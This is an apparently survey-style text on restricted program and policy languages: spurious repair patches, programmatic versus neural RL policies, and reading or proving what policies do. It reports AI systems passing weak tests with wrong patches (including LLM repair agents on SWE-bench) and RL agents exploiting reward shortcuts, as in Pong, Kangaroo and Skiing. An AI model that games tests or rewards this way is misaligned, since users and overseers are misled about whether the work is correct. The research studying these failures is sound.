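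A no-free-lunch theorem shows that, for a given number of counterexamples, a large enough grammar always contains a solution that the learner cannot return. For example, a memoryless policy in Karel assigns one of five actions to each of 16 observations. A counterexample is an observation with its correct action, so there are 16 × 5 = 80 possible counterexamples. A deterministic learner that may see only one of them can return at most 81 different policies, one as its first guess and one in response to each possible counterexample. If the language contains 82 or more policies, there is at least one that the learner cannot return. A different learner could return that policy but would miss others. If the language contains all 5¹⁶ policies, every learner has some problem on which it needs all 16 examples.

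Now suppose the language can test only frontIsClear. It allows 5² = 25 memoryless policies, and two examples, one for each result of the test, are always enough to leave exactly one that fits. The search can return only that policy, but the one the designer wanted is probably not among the 25.

Padhi and colleagues address this problem by running copies of a tool in parallel with grammars of different sizes and taking the first solution. All five tools failed less often this way. A version that interleaves the grammars in a single search was on average five times as fast as the winner of a 2018 competition. Taking the first solution is safe because the verifier has proved it correct. Designers who choose policies by test runs usually have no verifier, so they may use the first spurious program that passes every test.

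### Patches that pass the tests

Automatic program repair shows how often this happens, because people can read and check the results. A repair system takes a program that fails at least one of a set of tests and searches for an edit, called a patch, that makes the program pass them all. The kinds of edit it can make, and the places where it can make them, form a small language of patches.

Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation Systems*, examined two systems, SPR and Prophet, on 69 real defects in eight open-source applications. They varied the patch language in 16 ways for each defect, which gave 1,104 search spaces. For 45 of the defects, no search space contained a correct patch, and no defect had more than four in any space. Wrong patches that passed every test were typically hundreds to a thousand times as common as correct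 ones. In php, however, passing patches outnumbered correct ones only by tens to one. Its developers had written 8,471 tests, while no other application had more than 773.

Richer patch languages contained correct patches for more defects but often led to fewer correct repairs. The table shows Long and Rinard's results for Prophet, summed across all eight applications. The last three columns cover only the defects that have a correct patch in the language.

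| Patch language | Defects with a correct patch in the language | Correct patch found first | Wrong patch found first | No passing patch in 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits at 100 statements | 16 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Edits at 200 statements | 19 | 15 | 4 | 0 |
| Edits at 2,000 statements, with more kinds of edit | 24 | 6 | 11 | 7 |

The middle language did best. The smallest lacked correct patches for three defects that the middle one could repair. The largest had a correct patch for each of the 24 defects, but the search usually reached a wrong patch first or ran out of time.

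SPR and Prophet search the same patches in different orders. SPR orders them with hand-written rules, while Prophet uses a statistical model of past human fixes. With the middle language, SPR found the correct patch first for 11 defects and Prophet for 15. A preference learned from human fixes can therefore help a search return correct patches first, as a smaller grammar can, without removing any correct patches.

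### Kali, a system that could only delete

Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, examined what passing patches do. They started with GenProg, a prominent system whose developers had reported repairs for 55 of 105 defects. Only 110 of its 414 patches passed the tests. The rest were accepted only because the test scripts were faulty. Most of the scripts for libtiff, an image library, checked only that the program exited without reporting an error. For php, GenProg used the patched version of php to run the script that judged the patch. Qi and colleagues concluded that GenProg had correctly repaired 2 of the 105 defects.

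Of the 110 patches that passed, 104 amounted to a single deletion. Often the only test that used a feature was the one that failed because of the defect, so deleting the feature's code removed the failure without causing any other test to fail. Some patches removed faulty safety checks instead of correcting them. In libtiff, this brought back a security hole that could let an attacker run code remotely.

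Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a system that could do little except delete code. It could remove a statement or block, force an if-condition to be always true or always false, or make a function return early. Kali found passing patches for 27 defects and correct patches for 3. GenProg found passing patches for 18 and correct patches for 2. Of two other older systems, AE matched Kali on both counts, while RSRepair, which its developers had tried on only 24 of the 105 defects, found passing patches for 10 and correct patches for 2. Kali therefore did at least as well as the older systems, but for 24 of its 27 defects it found only wrong patches.

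Qi and colleagues corrected the scripts, added tests that exposed GenProg's wrong patches, and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches, all wrong. After they added two more tests, it produced none. One likely reason is that its language contained few correct patches.

A small language therefore reduces the number of spurious programs, but it may also leave out the right one. A repair system can then report that it found nothing, whereas a policy search normally returns whichever program scored highest. Suppose that three markers lie along a wall and belong in the corner at its end. The score adds 1 point for each marker in the corner and subtracts 1 for each marker anywhere else. In the full Karel language, this program scores 3:

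```
while frontIsClear:
    if markersPresent: pickMarker
    move
repeat 3 times: putMarker
```

Without putMarker, the last line is impossible. Leaving the markers alone scores −3, and the best available score is 0, which the first three lines earn by picking up all the markers and keeping them. Deleting putMarker made an earlier cleaning score safe, but here it makes the search return a program that removes all the markers it should have put in the corner.

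### Repair by language models

The repair systems of 2015 and 2016 used small patch languages and fairly crude preferences among patches. Language models can write almost any patch, but training on human code makes them much more likely to write some than others, which is in effect an extreme version of Prophet's approach.

A much smaller share of the patches these newer systems produce are spurious. In tests on Defects4J, a collection of faults in Java programs, *PracRepair* (2026) reports passing patches for 413 faults and correct ones for 333, using GPT-4o and given the location of each fault. About one in five of the faults with a passing patch therefore had no correct patch. This suggests that a strong preference can make up for a very large language, though the figure isn't directly comparable with Long and Rinard's ratios, which count all the passing patches that a search found.

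Helping a model find more patches can also produce more wrong ones. *BRIEF* (2026) tested a method that gives a repair system a plan before it writes code. With GPT-6-Luna, the plan raised the number of faults with a correct patch from 59 to 256. The number whose only passing patches were wrong also rose, from 15 to 80.

Other studies use SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues from Python projects. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) checked 877 patches that had passed its tests. The benchmark runs only some of each project's tests, and 7.8% of the patches failed when the researchers ran them all. They also generated new tests to compare each patch with the human fix, and 29.6% behaved differently. Not every difference is a mistake, and of the 77 such patches they inspected by hand, they judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could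 not decide about the other 51.

One of their examples looks much like the patches from 2015. A geometry library wrongly reported imaginary coordinates when a certain setting was off. The human fix corrected the check. The model's patch skipped the check whenever the setting was off, which removed the false reports but also let the library accept points that did have imaginary coordinates.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, strengthened the benchmark's tests and reran 11,041 patches from the 30 top-ranked systems that had passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, about one in five, and the leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. In one case, the original tests tried only text passwords, and 25 patches passed that failed on passwords stored as numbers.

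Stricter tests can also reject good patches. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the *SWE-ABS* team found 53 tasks where their new tests depended on details of the human fix, and revised or removed those tests before the main evaluation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* notes that developers' own tests can be too strict in the same way, because developers write them to check one change. Human judgement is harsher than either set of tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) estimates that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing patches, though the systems had no chance to respond to feedback as a human developer would.

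Searching harder against the same tests seems to make the problem slightly worse. In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) studied systems that generate their own tests from a task description. Wu and colleagues report that, in this study, 21.8% of the first patches that passed the generated tests failed hidden tests when the model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 33.0% when it was GPT-4o. After the models revised their patches in response to the generated tests, more patches passed, but the share of these that failed hidden tests rose to 25.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 35.9% for GPT-4o.

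A model can mistakenly treat a passing test as evidence that its repair worked when the test would have passed before the repair, even if the model isn't deliberately gaming its tests. In *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) reran each of the model's tests on the original faulty program and told the model the results. Compared with a general reminder, this reduced by 7.8 percentage points the share of runs that ended without adequate evidence of a repair, and the number of successful repairs did not detectably fall.

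## Programs against neural networks: what the restriction itself contributes

A policy chosen by test runs may fail in situations the tests left out. Researchers who write policies as programs have often reported that these work better than neural networks in such situations, for example on a new race track, in a larger maze or in a tighter parking space. If the language itself gives programs this advantage, designers have a reason to trust a restricted policy somewhat beyond its tests. But the programs usually read fewer sensors than the networks, and some earned less reward in training. When Rajabpour and colleagues trained networks under conditions similar to those of the programs, much of the advantage disappeared.

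### Three ways to find a program

Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, introduced Neurally Directed Program Search, or NDPS, and used it to drive a simulated racing car with 29 sensors. Their language offers PID controllers, a standard engineering tool for holding a reading near a target. A PID controller adds up three terms: the current gap between the target and the reading, the sum of recent gaps, and the latest change in the reading. A program can switch between controllers with if-statements. NDPS found this program for the accelerator, shown here in plainer notation:

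```
if the car is within 0.001 of the centre line: target = 0.44
else: target = 0.40
accelerate by    3.97 × (target − engine speed)
              +  0.01 × (sum of the last five gaps)
              + 48.79 × (previous engine speed − engine speed)
```

The search begins by training a neural driver with reinforcement learning and recording a lap. It then tries program templates, short ones first, and tunes their numbers until the program's actions resemble the network's. A slightly wrong program soon ends up where the network never went, such as heading for a wall, and the recorded lap doesn't show what to do there. So the program drives a lap of its own, the search checks what the network would have done at each moment, and the tuning starts again with the extra data. When Verma and colleagues left out these extra laps, twelve hours of searching produced no program that could finish the race.

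LEAPS, the method that Trivedi and colleagues built for Karel, does not need a neural policy to imitate. They generated 50,000 random programs, unrelated to any task, and used 35,000 of them to train two networks, one that turns a program into a list of numbers and one that turns the list back into a program. The training also gives similar lists to programs that behave alike. To solve a task, LEAPS samples lists, decodes them into programs, runs the programs, and samples again near the lists that scored best. The random programs are mostly short, so long programs are hard for the search to find.

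Inala and colleagues introduced state-machine policies in 2020, training them by alternating between a teacher and a student. In the parking task described earlier, the teacher searches for plain sequences of actions that get the car out of its space. The student is a state machine fitted to those sequences by grouping the actions into modes and then searching for conditions for switching between them. The teacher then looks for new sequences that score well but stay close to the student's behaviour, because a state machine cannot reproduce an arbitrary sequence.

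### Racing on unfamiliar tracks

On its training tracks, the neural driver easily beat the NDPS program. On four other tracks, the network always crashed and the program always finished. The program also handled faulty sensors better. Verma and colleagues blocked the sensors for engine speed and track position half the time. This ought to hurt the program more, since its accelerator depends on exactly those two. But on the easier track, the program covered 1,976 metres before crashing, while the network covered 21.

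Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the programs were safer on new tracks simply because they drove more slowly. A driver trained on gentle bends may never learn to brake for a sharp one. To test this, they changed the reward, which at each step is

speed × (β cos θ − |sin θ| − d),

where θ is the angle between the car and the track and d is the distance from the centre line. The original reward has β = 1. A car pointing straight along the track with d = 0.6 then earns 0.4 times its speed, so going faster pays. With β = 0.5, the same car earns −0.1 times its speed and does better to slow down. Speed still pays in the middle of the track, but it costs the driver more to be out of position.

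| Track | NDPS program | Network, β = 1 | Network, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | Crashed | 1:48 |
| E-Road | 1:51 | Crashed | 1:54 |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | Crashed | 3:13 |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | Crashed | 2:46 |

Lap times are in minutes and seconds, and the two tracks below each training track are its test tracks. Rajabpour and colleagues trained 30 cautious networks on G-Track-1, and 17 of them never learned to complete a lap. Of the other 13, 76% also completed G-Track-2 and 69% completed E-Road. On the harder Aalborg track, 11 of 15 networks never learned to complete a lap, but the other four all completed both test tracks. A designer would notice a driver that cannot finish its training track, so these failures increase the amount of training needed but do not make the successful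 networks less safe.

The Aalborg results are hard to reconcile with the idea that programs are inherently better at driving new tracks, because the cautious networks finished all three tracks and drove them faster than the program did. The program keeps some advantage on G-Track-1, where it lapped 16 seconds faster than the cautious networks and all three NDPS runs transferred. But three runs are very few. If each had only the networks' 76% chance of completing G-Track-2, all three would still complete it about 44% of the time.

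Rajabpour and colleagues took the β = 1 results from the 2018 study instead of retraining those networks, so other differences in training may have contributed to the improvement.

### Larger Karel grids

Trivedi and colleagues reported that LEAPS programs found on small grids worked perfectly on 100×100 grids in two tasks, climbing a staircase and finding a marker in a maze. A recurrent network with the same sensors scored 0.00 and 0.04 on the large grids. Rajabpour and colleagues replaced the recurrent network with the simpler network described earlier, whose only memory is its last action, and tested it on five tasks. Each entry below gives the score on the small grid, then on the 100×100 grid.

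| Task | LEAPS program | Recurrent network | Simple network with last action |
|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.13, 0.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 0.04 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| TopOff | 0.81, 0.21 | 0.63, 0.15 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.36, 0.37 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Harvester | 0.45, 0.00 | 0.32, 0.02 | 0.59, 0.04 |

The simple network matched or beat the programs on every task. It did badly only on Harvester, where the robot must collect a marker from every square. The large version of that test was also unfair to the network, because it stopped after 10,000 actions and collecting all of the nearly 10,000 markers takes about 20,000.

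Maze is the most informative row because all three policies had learned the small version using the same local sensors. The recurrent network still failed on the large version, so a short list of sensors was not enough to make a policy generalize to larger mazes. This is probably because a recurrent network can store details of the small mazes, such as the usual corridor length, while a policy that remembers only one action cannot.

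Rajabpour and colleagues also compare their network with one that took the whole grid as input, which scored 1.00 on the small Maze and 0.00 on the large one. Trivedi and colleagues had to retrain that network from scratch for the larger grid because the size of its input changed. Its score of 0.00 therefore shows that learning on a 100×100 grid is hard, not that a policy learned on a small grid fails on a large one.

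Finding the right network also took some work. The training settings that Rajabpour and colleagues tried allow 216 combinations, and they report perfect transfer on four of the five tasks for the best combination and four others. They chose the best one by its training scores, so they did not need results from the large grids.

### Tighter parking spaces

In the parking task, the gap between the two neighbouring cars was 12 to 13.5 units in training and 11 to 12 in the test. Rajabpour and colleagues trained 30 state machines and 15 neural networks and tested each from 100 starting positions in both conditions.

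| | State machines | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Solved all 100 in training | 2 of 30 | 6 of 15 |
| Solved all 100 in the test | 2 of 30 | 0 of 15 |
| Average success in training | 26% | 86% |
| Average success in the test | 16% | 18% |

Two state machines solved every test position and no network did, but the networks had a slightly higher average success rate. The state machines' average was lower because the other 28 solved only about 10% of the positions on average. The networks' successes were spread more evenly across policies.

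Two perfect policies against none is weak evidence by itself. If networks had the same 1 in 15 chance of being perfect, a batch of 15 would contain no perfect one about a third of the time. But a designer who can test only in the training conditions would keep the eight policies that were perfect there. The two state machines among them both stayed perfect in the tighter spaces, while none of the six networks did. If the type of policy made no difference, the two that transferred would both be state machines only one time in 28. This is the best sign in these experiments of an advantage specific to programs, though it is based on only two policies.

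### Inputs, optimisation and syntax

A program may transfer better than a neural network because it reads fewer inputs, because the search optimised it less well, or because of its syntax, meaning the loops, branches and built-in functions of its language. Only the syntax is specific to programs, since a designer can also remove a network's inputs or soften its reward.

Fewer inputs help because each extra sensor might match the right choices by coincidence. Suppose training covers ten junctions, the right choice at each is left or right, and an irrelevant yes-or-no sensor behaves like a coin toss. The sensor matches the right choice at all ten junctions with probability 1/1,024. With 29 such sensors, the chance of at least one false match is about 3%. If a policy can also test whether two sensors agree, the 406 possible pairs raise the chance to about one in three. With only two sensors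 and the same test, the chance is about 0.3%.

Karel's designers limited the inputs by leaving sensors out of the language. The racing language permitted all 29 sensors, but the search tried short templates first and so returned an accelerator program that used two. Rajabpour and colleagues got the benefit of limited inputs in Karel without any program. Their simple network is in effect a table with 80 rows and no loops or counters. In that sense the network was at least as restricted as the programs it beat, and the restriction that mattered was the list of sensors.

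Removing inputs does not make every new task easier. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that if the test task differs too much from the training task, no learning algorithm can generalize from one to the other. In its example, learning long division may be of no use for navigation. A short list of sensors can also omit one that the new task needs, as Karel's list omitted a compass.

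Weaker optimisation can help because the best policy for the training conditions is often not the best for a wider range of conditions. A robot can get out of many mazes by following the right-hand wall, but this is seldom the shortest route. A search that rewards speed in one maze will therefore discard wall-following if it can find a faster policy. *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (2025), which trains networks on planning problems, finds the same trade-off and notes that in some domains a policy that works on every problem cannot be optimal.

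There is less evidence for the syntax. Verma and colleagues also ran NDPS with if-statements removed from the language. On the easier track, the lap time went from 61.56 to 61.60 seconds, and on Aalborg it rose by about six seconds. What remains without the if-statements is a weighted sum of a few readings, which a very small network could compute. (They report no transfer tests for these simpler programs, so the if-statements may still have helped on new tracks.)

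A 2026 version of *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL*, by Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues, turns this into a general rule. Under this rule, a kind of policy can cope with new conditions if at least one policy of that kind does so and the search can find it. The paper argues that the languages in the racing, Karel and parking studies can express much the same behaviour as networks, so the comparisons mostly measured what each search happened to find.

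Syntax should matter more when a task needs a structure that networks have trouble learning. Rajabpour and colleagues designed SparseMaze as such a task, but the winning program also had a map that the network seems to have lacked. Tong et al. (2026), in *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, found a related weakness in language models trained to find shortest paths. The models handled new maps well but consistently failed when the paths were longer than those in training. A breadth-first search handles longer paths by repeating the same loop.

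### What happens if the search improves

Rajabpour and colleagues conjecture that the racing programs would stop transferring if the search found programs that earned more reward on the training tracks. The language allows faster driving, since the numbers 0.44 and 0.40 in the accelerator program above set the target engine speed and the grammar permits higher values. If the conjecture is right, the programs drove safely because NDPS had failed to find the reckless ones, and a better search would remove that protection even if the language stayed the same. A crash on a new track is a failure of ability rather than a sign of a bad goal, but the original reward encouraged the speed that leads to it.

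Verma, Le and colleagues (2019) had already run a partial test in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, which improved on NDPS with PROPEL. PROPEL adds a small neural correction to the current program, trains the correction on the reward, and then searches for a new program that imitates the two together. Repeating these steps lets the program improve beyond its first version. On the Aalborg track, the median lap time fell from 163 seconds with NDPS to 147 with PROPEL.

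The faster programs did not transfer to every track. Most of those trained on Aalborg crashed on Alpine-2, which the NDPS programs of 2018 had completed. Verma and colleagues trained policies on each of five tracks and tested them on the other four. The networks had mostly learned to finish laps on only three of their training tracks, so a fair comparison is limited to 12 pairs of training and test tracks. The PROPEL programs usually finished on 5 of the 12 and the networks on 2. When both finished, the networks were faster, in one case taking 91 seconds to the program's 201.

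PROPEL can also produce decision trees, which bear on the conjecture more directly. On two training tracks the trees drove at least as fast as the networks, with a median lap of 78.3 seconds against 78.8 on one of them. Verma and colleagues report that the trees transferred less well than the slower PID programs, as the conjecture predicts, but better than the networks, so the trees kept some of the advantage even at the networks' speed. However, the trees and the PID programs differed in language as well as speed. Some of the policies' caution may also have come from the slow hand-written controller that PROPEL started from, which never crashed. When Verma and colleagues started PROPEL from neural drivers instead, the resulting policies failed on several tracks.

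Newer methods search even better. Hu and colleagues report that their DiPRL programs scored 0.95 on a grid puzzle called DoorKey, against 0.97 for a standard neural method. On a simulated control task called Ant CrossMaze, DiPRL averaged 220 and the neural method −657. These rewards come from the training tasks, so they don't show how the programs perform when conditions change. Hu and colleagues warn that a short program can fail outside its training conditions. InnateCoder, by Moraes and colleagues, gets programs from a language model, cuts them into pieces, and searches by swapping the pieces into new programs. Moraes and colleagues tested it in Karel and a strategy game to measure how few trial runs the search needs, not whether the resulting programs transfer.

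Neural drivers have improved too. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* (Grooten, 2026) describes a single neural policy that can drive unfamiliar vehicles. In the realistic simulator Gran Turismo 7, it races 100 vehicles it never trained on, adapting to each from its recent experience without being told what has changed. New vehicles are a different test from new tracks, but given this result, the crashes of 2018 are a poor guide to what neural networks can do.

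A weak search is therefore an unreliable way to keep a car slow. Lowering β makes speed less attractive, and a cap on the target engine speed in the grammar would limit how fast a program can aim to go. Either should outlast a limit that exists only because the search stopped early.

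## Reading and proving what a restricted policy does

A designer who cannot rule out a bad policy may still catch one before using it. People can read a short program, and a computer can prove that some programs will never do certain things. In the video game Pong, for example, a readable policy exposed a shortcut that nobody had noticed in neural networks.

### From the screen to a decision tree

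*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) introduces SCoBots, game-playing agents that choose each action in stages that people can inspect. The first stage lists the objects on the screen, such as the ball and the two paddles in Pong, with their positions, sizes and colours. The second stage uses human-written functions to compute relations between objects, such as the vertical distance between two of them. A small neural network then learns from reward to choose actions based on these relations. After training, a decision tree that imitates the network replaces it, so every test in the final policy has a name that a person can understand. The objects came from the game's memory, with almost no errors. A learned detector would add a neural network at the start, where behaviour could go unnoticed.

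The relations make the tree much shorter. Suppose a Pong agent has to move up whenever its paddle is below the ball, and each can be at one of ten heights. A tree that can test the distance between them needs one test and two leaves, while one that can test only one height at a time needs at least 19 leaves, because it has to treat nearly every height separately. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the relations, the trees' scores fell in six of the nine games tested. The neural networks' scores fell noticeably in only one, since a network can compute distances from the objects' positions.

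### Watching the wrong paddle

The tree for Pong based its decisions on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This works because the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball, with a small delay. Delfosse and colleagues recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle during 100,000 frames of random play and found a correlation of 99.6%. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the opponent's paddle a more reliable guide.

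They checked this reading by making the opponent invisible while it kept playing. The SCoBots and ordinary neural agents both fell to roughly the level of random play. Researchers had previously examined such neural agents with importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect a network's output. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would hope. Unlike these maps, which show only that an object matters, the tree shows which quantity the agent compares with which threshold.

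The tree described a different agent, so it did not directly reveal the neural agents' shortcut, but it suggested the experiment that exposed it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), by Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, argues that altering the game is the only way to demonstrate such shortcuts in a neural agent. Without the tree, someone would have had to guess which alteration to try.

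Deleting the opponent from the list of objects fixed the problem. Agents trained without it scored 17.5 out of a possible 21, against 17.2 for agents that could see it, so the restriction did not lower their scores. They were also guaranteed to be able to play against an invisible opponent, because their inputs are the same whether the opponent is visible or not.

Deleting only the distance between the paddles would have made the shortcut less likely but, unlike deleting the opponent, would not have ruled it out. If the paddles' heights were still available separately, a tree could compare them with a long series of tests.

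*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) gave its Pong policy only the movements of the ball and of the player's own paddle. The policy therefore could not rely on the opponent's paddle, a shortcut the researchers did not know about. It achieved the perfect score of 21.

Delfosse and colleagues call the Pong shortcut goal misalignment, but it is a mild case. The agent relied on a bad cue for winning points, and without the cue it lost rather than competently pursuing something else.

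### Punching monkeys

The game Kangaroo is a clearer case of a wrong goal. The player is a mother kangaroo who is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points over time. The agents learned to stay there and punch. SCoBots trained without human guidance averaged 2,777 points, close to the human score of 3,035, but did not complete the level.

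Anyone who watches the game can see this problem, so the readable tree was less important than in Pong. Removing the punch from the policy language was also less attractive, because the kangaroo may need it to get past the monkeys. Delfosse and colleagues kept the punch and added a reward for moving left on some floors and right on others, along the route to the joey, with a smaller reward for climbing. The retrained agents completed the level. They could still have kept punching monkeys, but doing so no longer earned the most reward.

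A change to the reward can go wrong in the same way as the original reward. In Skiing, the player has to pass between pairs of flags but gets the points for doing so only at the end of the run. Delfosse and colleagues first added a reward at every step based on the skier's horizontal distances from the next two flags. The agent learned to stop between the flags and stay there, collecting the reward. It started moving again when they rewarded speed as well, and the final agents covered about 83% of the gap between random and human scores. The Kangaroo reward avoids this problem because it rewards movement, so standing still earns nothing extra.

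Readable policies can also contain shortcuts that nobody has found. Blüml and colleagues tested agents on altered Atari games, most of them easier than the originals, such as a road-crossing game in which all the cars have stopped. In a study of more than 120 people, players improved on 13 of 15 altered games. SCoBots with decision trees lost about 20% of their performance overall, less than the other agents, and lost less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games. Colour changes hardly affected agents that work from lists of objects, but most gameplay changes still caused large drops in performance.

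### What distillation loses

The tree in a SCoBot is distilled from a neural network, which means it is trained to copy what the network does. The distillation method is VIPER, by Bastani and colleagues. Like NDPS, the search that produced the racing programs, VIPER lets each copy play and trains the next one on what the network would have done in the situations that copy reached.

VIPER also gives more weight to situations where a mistake would do more harm. In Pong, the next move hardly matters when the ball is flying away from the player, but it decides the point when the ball is about to pass the paddle. A tree of 769 nodes trained with this weighting got a perfect score, while the smallest tree to do so without it had 7,967 nodes.

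A distilled copy can perform worse than the original. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) distilled neural agents for three games into trees. In the two Atari games, the trees kept about 99% to 103% of the networks' returns, excluding agents that only repeated one action. In LunarLander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft gently, the trees kept 82%, 55% and 46% of the returns of three differently trained networks.

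The 46% tree chose the same action as its network in 78% of situations. A simpler formula distilled from the same network agreed with it in only 73% of situations but earned almost twice the network's return. Agreement is a poor guide to performance because a few situations can decide the outcome. A designer who runs the network but reads the tree to understand it will be wrong about the network's action in about 22% of situations. Running the tree instead avoids this error but earns a lower return.

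Distillation is also harder for some tasks than others. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) produced about 40,000 small policies by copying neural networks. The copies almost always matched the networks on simple control tasks. They did worse on average on simulated robots and Atari games, and none solved Seaquest, a game described by 180 numbers at each step.

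### What a checker can decide

Reading can miss things, so a designer might prefer a proof. For general-purpose languages, there is a hard limit on what automatic checkers can do. Suppose a checker could take any robot program and always answer correctly whether the robot will ever go to the stairs. Give it this program, where P is some long calculation that doesn't move the robot:

```
run P
go to the stairs
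```

The robot reaches the stairs only if P finishes, so the checker would have to determine whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every P. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, extends the result to every property of what programs compute, except properties that all programs have or none has.

The theorem applies to checkers that must answer correctly for every program. A checker that sometimes returns no answer can still prove useful facts about many programs, and in some restricted languages a checker can answer correctly for every program. For example, a Karel robot in an 8×8 room with no markers has 256 combinations of square and direction. If its program has 20 internal states, the program and robot together have 5,120 possible states. After 5,120 steps, the program has either stopped or returned to an earlier state, in which case it will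 repeat the same steps forever. A checker can therefore run the program for 5,120 steps from every starting position and see whether the robot ever enters a forbidden square.

A check that is guaranteed to finish can still take too long. If each square may or may not hold a marker, the number of states rises to about 10²³, so practical checkers have to handle states in groups instead of listing each one.

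Decision trees suit this approach because they have no loops, and each leaf covers a simple range of readings. A checker can test, for example, whether a tree ever makes a lunar lander push itself downwards when it is close to the ground. This test concerns a single decision, so it needs no model of how the lander moves. Proving that the lander never crashes would also require a model of what happens after each decision.

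### What VIPER's trees provably do

Bastani and colleagues proved their strongest result for a toy version of Pong in which a wall replaces the opponent. Their distilled tree had 31 nodes and never lost in 50 test games. To prove that it could never lose, they only had to show that a ball starting in the upper half of the court always returns there within 40 steps, because the same argument applies after each return. They wrote the ball's motion and the tree's decisions as one large formula and gave it to Z3, a program that searches for counterexamples.

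Z3 found that the tree could lose when the ball started near the edge of the screen, because the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it. The original network didn't make this mistake, so distillation had introduced it, though it never appeared in the 50 test games. Bastani and colleagues found two separate fixes, adding a test at the top of the tree or making the paddle slightly longer. With either one, Z3 proved in under five seconds that the player never loses.

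Their other proofs cover less. For a cart that balances a pole while moving to the right, they used a simplified version of the physics to prove that the pole stays up for the first ten steps of a 200-step run. They had no model of how the real Atari Pong works, so they checked only the tree's robustness, meaning how far the readings can change before the tree changes its action. Each check took less than three seconds. On a neural network, the same check took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes for four situations and timed out after an hour on the fifth. But robustness doesn't show that an action is right, since a tree that follows the opponent's paddle could also pass the check.

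A second cart-pole experiment shows that a policy can earn a perfect score and still lack the property its designer wants. The task was to keep the pole up without moving the cart to the right. Both the network and its tree earned the full 200 points, but neither was stable, meaning that they didn't reliably bring the pole back to rest upright. The reward required only that the pole not fall too far. Bastani and colleagues could prove a tree stable near the upright position only after distilling a new one from a different controller, which was designed for stability.

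A proof also depends on its model of the world. Suppose a designer models Pong with an opponent whose paddle is always level with the ball. In that model, following the opponent is the same as following the ball, so Z3 could correctly prove that an agent that follows the opponent never misses. The proof would not apply to an opponent that stopped moving. The designer also has to think of the right property to check. Kohler and colleagues say that designing questions that cover all the risks is an open problem, and they used randomly generated questions to compare checking times.

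### How readable the programs are

A policy can be called readable because a person can work out one of its decisions or because they can understand all of it. VIPER's decision tree that plays Pong perfectly has 769 nodes, 385 of them leaves. If the tree were balanced, a person could work out its next move in at most nine tests. To understand the whole policy, they would have to read all 385 paths, any of which might contain a mistake.

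Small trees avoid this problem. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents a pole-balancing tree with only four paths, which is easy to explain in words. A second tree, with 29 nodes, may be too large to interpret completely, although a reader can see that two of its branches mirror each other. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) finds that cutting branches from distilled trees does not lower reward until the trees become too simple. It measures readability by the number of leaves and notes that studies with people are still needed.

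Kohler and colleagues also estimated how readable policies are without using human readers. They rewrote each policy as a plain sequence of Python steps, then used its running time to estimate how hard it is to follow one decision and its file size to estimate how hard it is to read the whole policy. Trees ran faster than neural networks, but small networks could have smaller files than trees. The best compromise between readability and reward was a small network for LunarLander and a tree for Pong.

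Qian and colleagues gave 50 participants a decision tree for the game Ms. Pac-Man and four sets of readings, and asked which action the tree would select. They conclude that their method preserves human comprehension and trust, but the task tests whether people can follow a tree, not whether they can notice a wrong goal. The printed tree shows only the first three levels of the full tree that earned the reported scores. Its tests also have no meaning to a human reader. The first checks whether "feature 13", a number produced by a neural network, is at most 0.81. If the SCoBots tree had tested "feature 13" instead of the distance to the opponent's paddle, reading it would not have exposed the shortcut.

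Language models can do some of the reading. In *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (2023), Bashir, Bowling and Lelis had GPT-4 explain in ordinary English programs that play a strategy game. A second copy of GPT-4 tried to rebuild each program from the explanation alone. The researchers then repeated the test after adding lines that didn't change the programs' behaviour.

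| | Original program | 10 useless lines added | 23 useless lines added | Another program picked at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same action chosen | 94.5% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 73.3% |
| Same match result | 84.0% | 70.5% | 49.0% | 61.5% |

With 23 useless lines, the rebuilt program was no closer to the original than another program picked at random from the same set. This matters for policies found by search, because a search that doesn't penalise length can leave in code that does nothing. GPT-4 is long outdated, and newer models probably handle a few dozen extra lines better.

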